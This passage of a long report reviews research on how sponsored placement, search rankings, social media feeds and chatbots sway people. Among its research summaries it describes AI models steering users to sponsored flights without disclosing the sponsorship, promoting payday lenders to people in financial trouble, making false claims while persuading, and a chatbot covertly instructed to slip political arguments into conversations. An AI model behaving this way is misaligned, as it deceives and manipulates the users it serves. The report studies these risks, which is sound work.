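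The models also recommended the sponsored flight more often to customers who seemed rich. They did so 64% of the time on average when the prompt described the customer as, say, a neurosurgeon, compared with 49% for customers in less privileged circumstances. People who can least afford the more expensive flight are therefore steered to it less often, but a chatbot may also use what it infers about users to get some of them to pay more.

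In another test, the user asked to book a specific airline that was not a sponsor. Grok 4.1 Fast brought up a sponsored alternative every time, and GPT-5.1 did so in most trials. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about the flights, but when models brought up the sponsored flight, they did not mention the sponsorship about 65% of the time on average, although nobody had told them to hide it.

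Many models recommended the sponsored flight less often when the site's system prompt told them to consider only the customer's interests, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini usually recommended it more, often in over 90% of trials. The researchers do not explain why.

This experiment measured what models recommend, and no one bought a ticket. The eBook experiment measured what people choose, but neither shows how many travellers would pay several hundred dollars extra on a chatbot's advice. That gap in the evidence matters less when an AI agent makes the purchase. In *CAVEAT* (2026), a test of shopping agents, OpenAI's newer GPT-5.6 Sol, on a low setting, bought the best product every time in an ordinary shop, but only 63% of the time with sponsored placement switched on. Moving one inferior product into a sponsored slot raised the number of times the model bought it from 0 to 48 out of 60, whereas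 the human readers had barely responded to placement.

### Asking for a table

Users have a simple defence against sponsored recommendations, at least for flights. Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the flight experiment on ten open-weight models and two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. They added a short request to the user's message, asking the chatbot to put all the flights in a neutral comparison table and then pick the cheapest acceptable one. Sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0% on the open-weight models, and from 53.0% to zero on the OpenAI models.

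The table probably explains only part of the drop, because the request also told the model how to choose. Asking it instead to pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule and not discuss sponsorship lowered the rates to 2.4% and 6.5% without a table. Asking it only to act as an independent adviser worked much less well, leaving the rates at 20.1% and 16.5%. Flights on similar schedules are easy to rank by price, but a user comparing health insurance would have to know which columns the table needs, and a model that favours a sponsor could still choose columns that make the sponsor look good.

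Maier and colleagues, like many researchers, used a language model to classify the answers, and they also found that the exact rates depend on which model is used. On the same set of answers from the open-weight models, one classifier labelled 47% as sponsored recommendations and another labelled 71%. The table still reduced the rate to below 2% according to all three classifiers they tried.

Harmful products are the exception. Both teams tested how chatbots respond when a user in financial trouble asks for advice and the system prompt tells them to promote payday lenders, which make short-term loans at very high cost. In the original experiment, nine of ten models suggested the lenders at least 60% of the time, even though the prompt said to do so only when necessary for the user's benefit. Claude Opus 4.5 almost never did. In the replication, the two OpenAI models promoted them in all 200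 trials and the open-weight models in 958 of 1,000. The replication counted replies that contained lenders' names or phrases such as "payday loan", so the totals could include some warnings, and the researchers checked only 30 replies by hand.

They did not try the comparison table on the loans. They argue that it would be little use, because someone desperate for cash is in no position to shop around. A table of payday lenders might help the user find the least bad one, but the user would be better off with a chatbot that suggested something other than a payday loan.

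### Why a label does less in a conversation

On a results page, users can skip the block labeled "Sponsored" and read unpaid results that the advertiser did not write. In a chatbot conversation, the same model describes both the sponsored product and its rivals. The label in the eBook experiment identified the sponsored book, but much of the persuasion seems to have come from the lukewarm descriptions of the other four, which had no label. The models promoted the sponsored book just as strongly with the label as without it, and occasionally presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

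People may also overlook the label. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, gave 179 people a chatbot with no ads, one with ads woven into its answers, or one with the same kind of ads and a disclosure. Of those given the disclosure, 49% noticed no ads. Some participants noticed products in the answers but didn't think of them as advertising. People rated answers with undisclosed ads as more credible and helpful than answers with no ads, but found the chatbot less trustworthy when it disclosed the ads. Labelling ads may therefore reduce users' trust without protecting them much.

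The evidence that labels fail is weaker than it looks. In the eBook experiment, the label and warning lowered sponsored choices by 5.7 points, but the margin of error runs from a fall of 15.2 points to a rise of 3.8, so a useful effect is quite possible. The labelled and unlabelled versions also ran about two weeks apart, as parts of separate studies, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

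The experiment also did not test a search page with labels, so it cannot show whether labels work better there. Search users often fail to recognise ads too. The low detection score does not prove that people missed the labels, because the question was about "bias". A reader could see the word "Sponsored", reasonably decide that the free book looked good anyway and truthfully report no bias.

Labels face a further obstacle when an AI agent shops through outside tools, because the user sees a label only if the model passes it on. In *Ads for Agents*, Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026) looked for ads in the results that such tools return. They found signs of advertising on fewer than 1% of the 101,363 public tool servers they could examine, but only 9.3% of the 6,499 ads they collected carried an explicit sponsored label. Even a model designed to disclose ads might fail to identify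 the rest.

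## How far can search rankings and social media feeds move political opinion?

In the eBook experiment, putting sponsored books at the top of a list barely affected what people chose. Search results about politicians seem to have more influence, at least when the searcher knows little about them. In 2015 the psychologist Robert Epstein and his colleague Ronald Robertson published five experiments in which they changed only the order of search results. Undecided voters moved towards whichever candidate the top results favoured. They called this the search engine manipulation effect, and Epstein (2023) included the whole paper in his testimony to a US Senate committee.

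### Five experiments with a mock search engine

For the first three experiments, Epstein and Robertson recruited 306 people in the San Diego area and asked them to choose between Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott, rivals for Australian prime minister in 2010. Few Americans had an opinion about either. The participants read short biographies, said whom they would vote for, and then had up to 15 minutes on a mock search engine that listed 30 real web pages, six to a screen. One group got the pages most favourable to Gillard first, another got those most favourable to Abbott first, and a third got an order that favoured neither. Afterwards, all the participants said again whom they would vote for.

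In the second and third experiments, the researchers disguised the bias by moving one page that favoured the other candidate up to fourth or third place. The fourth experiment repeated the third online with 2,100 people from all 50 US states. The fifth took place in India during the 2014 general election, with 2,150 people who had not yet voted. They chose between Rahul Gandhi, Arvind Kejriwal and Narendra Modi, and most were very familiar with all three.

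The main measure, "vote manipulation power" (VMP), is the percentage increase in the number of people who back the candidate their search results favour. In the first experiment, that number rose from 31 before searching to 46 afterwards in the two biased groups combined, a VMP of 48%.

| Experiment | Participants | VMP | Showed no awareness of bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego, no disguise | 102 | 48.4% | 75% |
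| San Diego, light disguise | 102 | 63.3% | 85% |
| San Diego, stronger disguise | 102 | 36.7% | 100% |
| United States, stronger disguise | 2,100 | 37.1% | 91.4% |
| India, during an election | 2,150 | 10.6% | 99.5% |

The last column probably overstates how well the bias was hidden. The researchers asked only whether anything about the rankings had "bothered" people, to avoid suggesting bias to them, and they admit that they probably missed some who noticed it. Noticing the bias didn't clearly protect people from its influence. In the large American experiment, VMP was 45% among the 120 people who noticed the bias and 36% among the rest.

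Order mattered a lot here but little for eBooks, probably because a shopper can skim a handful of book descriptions in a minute, whereas nobody reads 30 web pages in a quarter of an hour. The order therefore determined which arguments people saw at all.

### What "20% or more" means

According to the paper's summary, biased rankings can shift undecided voters' preferences "by 20% or more". This percentage is the increase in the favoured candidate's support relative to its starting level. If 100 undecided voters are evenly split, a vote manipulation power of 20% raises that candidate's support from 50 to 60, giving a 20-point lead. One voter in ten has switched, though most readers would take the figure to mean one in five.

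Epstein and Robertson use VMP to estimate the largest winning margin that a search engine could overturn in a two-candidate race:

W = i × u × VMP

Here i is the share of voters with internet access and u is the share of those online voters who are undecided. In the paper's example, i is 80%, u is 10% and VMP is 25%, so W is 2%. With 1,000 voters, 800 would be online and 80 of them undecided, 40 on each side. Biased results would shift 10 votes from the rival to the favoured candidate, who would then lead by 50 to 30, a gap of 20 votes or 2% of the electorate. The researchers report that the winner's margin is below 3% in nearly a quarter of national elections.

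### The case against the large numbers

The computer scientist Katharina Zweig reanalysed the results for AlgorithmWatch, a research and campaign group in Berlin. In *Watching the watchers*, she points out that VMP adds together the shifts towards every candidate, although a real manipulator would favour only one. She prefers to count the share of all voters who moved. In India, Gandhi gained 29 supporters among the 709 people whose results favoured him (4%), Kejriwal 16 of 688 (2%) and Modi 32 of 753 (4%). Zweig accepts that shifts of this size would matter in a close race.

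Zweig also found that Epstein and Robertson got the 20% in the summary by leaving out 56 Indian participants who had moved away from the candidate favoured by the search results they saw. Leaving them out raised VMP from 10.6% to 19.8%. Epstein and Robertson argued that a search engine could learn to recognise such people and not show them biased results. Epstein often quotes a larger figure, 80%, which comes from moderate Republicans in the American online experiment. Zweig objects that anyone who checks enough small groups will find one with a huge effect by chance.

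Her criticism of the formula is less convincing. She rejects it because VMP combines the shifts towards both candidates. But if the undecided voters start out evenly split, VMP is about twice the average share who switch, and each switch changes the margin by two votes. The formula therefore gives roughly the right margin, even though the paper wrongly describes VMP as the proportion of undecided voters who can be swayed. The bigger problem is the 25% figure used in the example. Replacing it with India's 10.6% reduces the margin from 2% to about 0.8%.

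Even the Indian figure comes from an artificial setting. Participants searched once, for about five minutes on average, on a page where the researchers had chosen every result. They voted again immediately afterwards, before they could talk to a friend or see a rival's advertisement. Epstein and Robertson concede that the effect might last only hours. They expect weeks of biased results to strengthen it, but voters would also hear from both campaigns during those weeks. VMP was also far lower in India than in the American experiments, perhaps because the Indian voters already had a lot of other information about the candidates.

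Several of the later replications come from Epstein's own group. *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*, from 2022, found a VMP of 44.1% with ordinary biased results and 48.7% when a box above the results gave a direct answer, a difference that could be due to chance. *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all*, from 2024, closely replicated the earlier work and extended it beyond politics. A 2025 study, *The "multiple exposure effect" (MEE)*, reports that repeated exposure to similarly biased content can enlarge the shift. Another 2025 study, *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)*, still describes the 2015 result as a shift in the preferences of "between 20% and 80% of undecided voters", a range that Zweig's analysis rules out.

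In 2021, however, an independent test by Tim Draws and colleagues found that the order of search results made no detectable difference to how far opinions moved. They gave people with mild opinions on five debated topics search results that were balanced overall, and varied how strongly the order favoured one side. Further analysis suggested that people moved towards whichever view was more common among the pages they read. If so, a search engine trying to sway people would have to keep them from reading one side's pages, which is easier when there are too many results to get through.

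Epstein has made much larger claims in public, writing in ProMarket that Google "has likely been determining the outcomes of upwards of 25 percent" of the world's national elections. His experiments cannot establish this. They show what happens when somebody deliberately puts the pages most favourable to one candidate first. To support his claim about real elections, he would need evidence that Google's results consistently favour one side in many countries, and that they move enough votes to account for the winner's margin.

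### What Facebook tested on its users

On the day of the 2010 US congressional elections, Facebook ran a test on about 61 million American users to see whether it could raise turnout. Nearly all of them saw a reminder to vote, with pictures of friends who had clicked a button to say they had voted. Small comparison groups saw the reminder without the pictures, or no reminder. The researchers checked public voting records for some of the users and estimated that the message with pictures produced about 340,000 extra votes, mostly from friends of the people who had seen it. The plain reminder had no measurable effect.

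Epstein and Robertson cite a warning by the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain that Facebook could have shown its reminder to vote only to people likely to support one party, which he called "digital gerrymandering". Each user would have seen an accurate, public-spirited message, and no one would have had to change their mind.

In January 2012 Facebook tested whether it could affect the moods of 689,003 users. For a week it hid some of the positive posts from one group's feeds and some of the negative posts from another's. Those who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand in their own posts. The effect was tiny, and word counts are a crude measure of mood. When the results came out in 2014, the public objected mainly to Facebook's failure to ask users for permission. The company had relied on its general terms of use, and the journal published a note of concern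 about consent.

The two experiments show that whoever controls a feed can change what very large numbers of people see, and measure the result to a fraction of a per cent, without the users noticing. They don't show that Facebook could swing an election or make a country miserable. Outsiders know about the experiments because Facebook's researchers chose to publish them.

### Switching the algorithm off, and on

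The largest test of whether feeds change political attitudes found almost no effect. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, replaced some consenting users' ranked feeds with chronological ones, which show the newest posts first. These users spent less time on the platforms and saw a different mix of political content, but after three months the researchers detected no change in their political attitudes or polarisation. Critics have since pointed out that Meta took emergency measures around the election that changed its ranking, so the ranked feed used for comparison differed from the usual one.

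Three years later, in the summer of 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues tested the change in both directions on X (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). X let its users choose between a chronological feed and a ranked one, so the researchers could run the experiment without the company's help. They paid American users to spend about seven weeks on a randomly assigned feed, and 4,965 people completed the study. About three quarters had been using the ranked feed beforehand.

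Among the roughly 1,200 people who had been using the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on moved opinions to the right. They became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues Republicans stress, such as immigration and crime. They were also 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively.

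Gauthier and colleagues also combined the survey questions into broader scales, on which answers shifted by 0.08 to 0.12 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers are spread). For all the political questions together, the estimate was 0.12, with a margin of error from 0.04 to 0.21. If answers follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.12 would move someone from the middle of the group to a position more conservative than about 55% of it.

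These changes are modest, but seven weeks is a short time. People did not change which party they identified with or become more hostile to the other party. The researchers did not measure votes. The changes seem to have come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly moved.

Among the other 3,759 people, who had started on the ranked feed, switching the algorithm off had no detectable effect on political views. The academics found the same on Facebook and Instagram.

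### Why both results can be true

Gauthier and colleagues argue that the algorithm changes whom people follow, and that people keep following those accounts after it is turned off. For example, a user might follow 50 accounts, none of them political. The ranked feed shows her a conservative activist's posts, she likes them and she follows the activist. If she then switches to the chronological feed, she still sees the activist's posts, because that feed shows posts from the accounts she follows. By the time a researcher turns off the algorithm, it has already had much of its effect.

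The data fit this explanation. Participants saved the first 100 posts from both of their feeds, and conservative posts made up 17.1% of the ranked feeds, compared with 14.6% of the chronological ones. Posts from news organisations made up 11.3% of the ranked feeds, compared with 26.7% of the chronological ones. After seven weeks, 11.7% of the people who had switched to the ranked feed followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who had stayed on the chronological feed. Switching the algorithm off did not lead people to unfollow anyone in particular.

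Following political accounts can also move opinions in the other direction. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025) describes a field experiment in which researchers encouraged young adults to follow progressive-minded video creators during the 2024 US elections. The participants' policy views moved to the left.

Other explanations are possible. Users have to seek out the chronological feed on X, and those who had done so were older and better educated than other users. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for such differences, but people who like to control their own feed may also react differently when they lose that control. The two platforms also differ. Nobody has run the other half of the Meta experiment, which would give a ranked feed to Facebook users who have never had one, and such users would be hard to find after so many years of ranked feeds.

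### An algorithm's lean and its owner's wishes

Twitter's own researchers had found a similar rightward lean before Elon Musk bought the company, so the shift may not be due to him. Their experiment, which covered about two million users, showed that the ranked feed boosted right-leaning politicians and news sources more than left-leaning ones. A ranking system can favour one side without anyone intending it if that side's posts get more of whatever the system rewards.

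*Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues, 2025), a University of Washington study, compared the ranked feeds of 806 American users with the chronological feeds they would have seen at the same moment. Smitha Milli and colleagues had collected the feeds in February 2023. Right-leaning accounts reached more people in the ranked feeds, among both Democrats and Republicans.

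The researchers then adjusted for how each account behaved. Accounts that posted more to stir up conflict gained reach, and such posts made up 30% of the average right-leaning account's output, compared with 22% for left-leaning accounts and 12% for neutral ones. Accounts that Musk had replied to or reposted gained even more, and these included 17% of the right-leaning accounts but only 4% of the left-leaning ones. After these adjustments, right-leaning accounts no longer had an advantage over neutral ones. Left-leaning accounts still lost some reach, which the analysis does not explain. These findings are all correlations, since Musk's replies were not assigned at random.

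So the algorithm's political lean is poor evidence of what its owner wants. An owner who learns of the lean and likes it can leave it in place, and outsiders would find that choice even harder to prove than an order to create the lean.

The feed experiments also tested a ranking that, as far as anyone knows, was meant mainly to hold people's attention. Someone who controlled a feed and set out to persuade people might change their opinions more. In an experiment cited by Gauthier and colleagues, independent researchers used a browser extension to move posts expressing partisan hostility up or down in people's X feeds, which changed how users felt about the opposing party.

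### How X ranked Musk's own posts

The best evidence of an owner intervening in the ranking concerns Musk's own account. During the Super Bowl on 12 February 2023, he and President Joe Biden posted support for the Philadelphia Eagles. Biden's post got nearly 29 million views and Musk's about 9.1 million. According to Platformer's *Yes, Elon Musk created a special system for showing you all his tweets first* (2023), Musk flew back to California that night, and about 80 people worked on what his cousin called an "issue with engagement". By Monday afternoon they had changed the code to multiply his posts' ranking scores by 1,000. The company later lowered the multiplier but did not remove it, the newsletter reported, citing internal documents and people familiar with the events.

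The engineers had some reason to suspect a fault, because by some internal estimates Musk's posts had been appearing only about half as often as the system's normal rules implied. Musk denied the report on 17 February, in a post quoted in Engadget's *Elon Musk reportedly had his own tweets prioritized out of jealousy* (2023). He said it was false, citing his figures for the past six months, and mentioned a temporary bug.

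Data from outside the company fit Platformer's account better than Musk's denial. *Cross-platform impact of social media algorithmic adjustments on public discourse* (2024) found an abnormal jump in views of Musk's posts from 13 to 16 February and none for Biden's. Each viewer was no more likely than before to respond to a post, so the posts had not suddenly become more appealing. Milli and colleagues happened to be collecting users' feeds that month. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) reported that Musk's account was amplified far more than any other in those feeds. In a politically balanced set of 376 of these users, Efstratiou and colleagues found Musk's posts in 94 of the chronological feeds and 179 of the ranked ones. Posts from Biden's official account, which came second, appeared in 74 chronological feeds and 68 ranked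 ones. A bug could have produced the same pattern, but it would have had to affect Musk's account on the day his staff were trying to increase its reach.

The favouritism wasn't always partisan. In March 2023 Platformer reported that Twitter had been giving extra visibility to a list of 35 prominent accounts. The list included Musk, the basketball player LeBron James and the left-wing congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, according to Fortune (2023).

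The evidence for 2024 is weaker. Graham and Andrejevic (2024) found that after Musk endorsed Trump on 13 July, views of Musk's posts rose by 138%, compared with 57% for a set of other prominent political accounts. X may have boosted his posts again, but he had also just become one of the most important figures in the campaign, which would attract readers even without a boost. Graham and Andrejevic say that nobody can settle the question without access to X's systems.

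A test by Fortune (2024) has the same limitation. Its reporters created 12 accounts that did not follow Musk, and his posts appeared in all 12 feeds within two sessions. The platform could be giving his posts a special boost, or it could simply be showing new users the most popular accounts.

French investigators may be able to find out more. In May 2026 the Paris prosecutor put investigating judges in charge of a case that includes alleged abuse of X's algorithms (Reuters, *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X*, 2026). The prosecutor asked them to place Musk and his companies under formal investigation. Musk had failed to appear for questioning in April.

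## How far can a conversation with an AI system move opinion?

Search engines and feeds influence people by choosing whose words they see. A chatbot can argue a case itself and answer objections for as long as the user keeps replying. In experiments, one conversation of about ten minutes often moves political opinions by around 10 points on a 100-point scale. But in nearly all of these experiments, researchers paid people to discuss a political topic with a chatbot instructed to persuade them. When researchers had a chatbot slip its arguments into people's everyday conversations for eight weeks, opinions barely moved.

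### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults and 19 language models. Participants rated a political statement from 0 (disagree) to 100 (agree), chatted with a model that argued for one side, and then rated the statement again. The chats covered 707 issues and lasted nine minutes on average. Across all the versions tested, they moved ratings towards the model's side by an average of 9.4 points, compared with people who had no persuasive conversation.

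This does not mean that 9.4% of people changed sides. Someone who moves from 20 to 30 still disagrees with the statement.

The researchers then compared different ways of making a model more persuasive:

| Change to the chatbot | Extra shift in opinion |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's newer post-training of GPT-4o | +3.5 points |
| Picking the most persuasive of several draft replies (open-weight models) | +2.3 points |
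| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | +2.3 points |
| Ten times more computing power in training | +1.6 points |
| Picking the most persuasive of several draft replies (commercial models) | +0.6 points |
| Tailoring the arguments to the user | +0.4 points |

The first row compares the August 2024 and March 2025 versions of GPT-4o, which the researchers believe are the same size. They attribute the difference in persuasiveness to post-training, which OpenAI does in private. So a developer can apparently make a chatbot much more persuasive without making it bigger, and outsiders would see only the result.

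The researchers trained a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a reply would move the user. At each turn the chatbot wrote at least 12 drafts and sent the one predicted to move the user most. This raised the effect of a small open-weight model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to about 9, level with the older GPT-4o. A group with little money could therefore build a persuasive chatbot too, and no company's safeguards would stop it.

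Tailoring did little, despite how much people worry about it. The models got the user's own explanation of their views, and in some versions their age, gender and party, but the gain never exceeded one point. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear benefit from either tailoring or interaction. In the British experiments, however, a conversation was 41 to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. Those experiments had very large samples, which made a difference of three or four points easier to detect.

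Giving people a lot of information was the most persuasive of eight strategies. It moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was told only to be as persuasive as it could. Appealing to the user's moral values moved opinion less than that basic instruction did. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

### More claims, more errors

The models were less accurate when they made more claims. Overall, an automated fact-checker, whose ratings agreed closely with those of professionals, rated 81% of their claims accurate. For the March 2025 GPT-4o, the share was 78% without instructions to use facts and 62% with them. The researchers estimate that a chatbot combining all the most persuasive settings would move opinion by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who started out disagreeing, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

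The errors don't seem to make chatbots more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make things up, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. David Rand, a senior author, suspects that a model pushed for more and more facts eventually runs out of true ones, according to Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*. A controller who wanted to persuade people would then not particularly need to lie, but would probably end up spreading some false claims.

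### Changing minds about a candidate

Opinions on a rent policy may be easier to shift than a choice of president. Before the 2024 US election, Hause Lin, Rand and colleagues tested whether chatbots arguing for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump could sway voters. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the 2,306 participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him.

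In Canada and Poland, the same method moved opposing voters by about 10 points. Rand said about one person in ten there reported a change in voting intention, compared with one in 25 in the United States (News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*). Americans had already lived through one Trump presidency, which may have made them harder to persuade. In Epstein and Robertson's search experiments, Indian voters who knew the candidates well also shifted less.

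Even the American effect is large for politics, where Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, put the realistic effect of advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point. They add that about a third of the chatbots' effect remained after a month. Chatbots that argued for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries, although the researchers had told every chatbot to stick to facts.

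### AI against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with people who are good at persuasion. Participants discussed one of ten British policy questions by text with a partner, without being told whether the partner was a person or an AI model. In most groups, the human persuaders competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters among them had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions.

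| Persuader | Preparation | Shift in opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | none | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | a week's notice | 6.9 points |
| Winners of an online persuasion tournament | four days' notice and about 13 practice chats | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | three weeks' notice and 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | about 8 more hours, with a coaching tool | 9.7 points |
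| AI at human speed and length | – | about 10 points |
| AI without limits | – | about 13 points |

The coaching tool let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They made more claims afterwards, but their improvement could be due to chance. No individual human did better than the AI's average. Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48% of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34% of those who talked to a human.

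The AI was more persuasive than the debaters because it wrote more. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it was no longer more persuasive than the coached debaters. Participants were also poor at spotting errors. Whether they thought a partner had lied had almost no relation to the share of that partner's claims that were false.

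Communicating by text suits a language model but deprives canvassers of the voice and physical presence they normally rely on. The result may not apply to doorstep conversations, but the comparison is fair for chatbots, which people already use through text.

In a separate test, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. They increased the average gift by about 7 pence compared with an unrelated conversation, and the AI increased it by about 21 pence.

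Most of this influence faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months after the policy conversations and found that the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. In the 2025 experiments, about two fifths of the effect remained after one month. A controller who wanted to swing an election would therefore have to reach people shortly before the vote or keep persuading them until then.

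### Eight weeks of hidden arguments

A controller who wants to stay hidden can't invite users to a political debate. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion that such a controller could use. They built a chatbot, recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and gave them four weeks to get used to it. They then randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups.

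For the next eight weeks, 1,422 of them used a chatbot with a secret instruction in its system prompt. Whenever a conversation touched on subjects such as jobs, money or taxes, the chatbot was to argue against the user's own view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone. It could do so at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only where it would seem natural. The others used the chatbot without this instruction, and 632 of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

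The researchers counted support for a $1,500 monthly payment as a yes vote in an imaginary referendum. Eight weeks of hidden arguments shifted the vote by an estimated one percentage point, with a margin of error from −1.6 to 3.7, so the true effect could be zero. The single open conversation shifted it by 21 points.

On a fuller, three-question scale, the hidden arguments had an effect of 0.034 standard deviations, which was barely statistically significant. The open conversation had an effect of 0.36 standard deviations. That is 0.49 of a point on a scale from 1 to 5, or about 12 points on a scale from 0 to 100, so this chatbot was about as persuasive in open argument as the AI that beat the debaters. The hidden arguments' effect was about one point on the 0 to 100 scale.

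### Why the hidden arguments did so little

Most conversations gave the chatbot no chance to bring up basic income. After five weeks, only a third of the people in the hidden-argument group had seen it mentioned at all. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. This raised the share to 60% by the end of the study, but the chatbot still mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

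The hidden arguments also had little effect on the people who saw them. The secret instruction raised the share of people who saw the intended argument by 51 percentage points. Dividing the overall effect of 0.034 standard deviations by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 standard deviations for those people, a fifth of the open conversation's effect. A typical hidden argument ran to 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. People whose usual topics gave the chatbot more chances to raise the argument saw it more than twice as often as others, but their opinions moved no further.

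Even with this restrained approach, people in the hidden-argument group were slightly more likely to say the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it. They did not use it any less during the experiment. Arguing harder would probably have persuaded more people, but it would also have been easier to notice.

A smaller test in the same project is less reassuring. In the first four weeks, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had instructions to give some of them a favourable view and others a balanced one. The favourable version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, five times the effect of the hidden arguments on basic income. Three weeks later the difference was still 0.10. So an instruction in the system prompt can work reasonably well when the user is already discussing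 the subject.

A controller could therefore wait for users to raise politics and then slant the answers. An analysis by Anthropic, which Velez and colleagues cite, found that about 5.75% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026 touched on politics, public policy or social issues. At that rate, someone who has ten conversations a week would reach such a topic about once every two weeks. Elections and voting came up in 0.51% of conversations, and only about one in 10,000 included a request for advice on how to vote.

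Slanting every political answer would create far more opportunities to persuade people than waiting for a chance to mention basic income. But it would change answers on many subjects, giving outside testers more chances to catch it. The people who bring up politics are also likely to be the most politically engaged, who are usually the hardest to persuade.

### When people think the chatbot is biased

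In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) studied what happens when users suspect a chatbot of political bias. The participants were 2,144 Americans who held a belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control works as its supporters claim. Some first read a warning that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. The strongest version included a photograph of Sam Altman with Trump or with the Democrat Nancy Pelosi, whichever the participant was likely to dislike. ChatGPT then tried to change participants' minds in a three-round conversation.

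Agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 without a warning, and by 0.86 points, or 28% less, with the strongest warning. Among people who had held the belief firmly, 34% completely reversed their view without a warning, compared with 22% with the strongest one. People who saw the strongest warning also wrote more and argued back more.

A reputation for neutrality therefore helps a controller who wants to persuade, and an owner known for strong political views may find a chatbot less useful for this. But nearly three quarters of the effect remained even after the strongest warning. The warning also reduced the influence of a chatbot that was correcting what economists consider mistakes. Politicians could protect their supporters' errors in the same way by calling an accurate chatbot biased.

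### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

The same persuasive ability can correct false beliefs that many psychologists had thought evidence could almost never change. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then answered that evidence in a three-round conversation lasting about eight minutes. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average and had not recovered two months later. In September 2026 Costello and colleagues corrected the number of people in the main analyses from 2,190 to 2,044, but both findings held.

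A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of a sample of the model's claims as true and none as false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*. The model's task was easier than that of the chatbots in the British experiments, since there is plenty of accurate evidence that the moon landings were real. This difference may also help explain why the change lasted. People can remember that a particular piece of evidence is wrong, whereas news and friends keep reshaping their opinions on immigration.

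Language models can also persuade people to believe conspiracy theories, as they did in a 2026 experiment by Costello and others that Hackenburg and colleagues cite.

### Years of use, omissions and people who did not volunteer

Eight weeks is short compared with the years someone may spend using one assistant. Velez and colleagues saw no sign in their weekly surveys that the effect was growing, which is some evidence against slow accumulation. However, their participants had known the chatbot for only a month when the hidden arguments began, and could easily get information elsewhere. The effect was 0.060 standard deviations among people who trusted the chatbot and 0.021 among the rest, a gap that may be due to chance. Someone who relies on one assistant for news, work and personal advice might trust it much more and see less that contradicts it. Nobody has tested this, and it would be hard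 to test ethically.

The experiments also provide little evidence about the effect of omission. Researchers told the models to make arguments, which users can notice and dispute, unlike an omission. Rand warned that arguments built on accurate claims "can still mislead by omission", and in the eBook experiment the models promoted sponsored books partly by saying little about the others. The social media test comes closest to measuring the effect of omission in politics, because it compared a favourable account with a balanced one, but it did not separate the effect of what the chatbot added from that of what it left out.

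Finally, the participants chose to take part. Velez and colleagues invited 4.97 million voters and enrolled 4,423, fewer than one in a thousand. Those who joined were more Democratic and more likely to vote than the people invited, and the consent form told them they might see persuasive information. The British experiments relied on people who take online surveys for money. Someone who would never sign up might ignore a chatbot's political remarks or be less on guard against them.

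## What did private owners do with the telegraph, newspapers and television?

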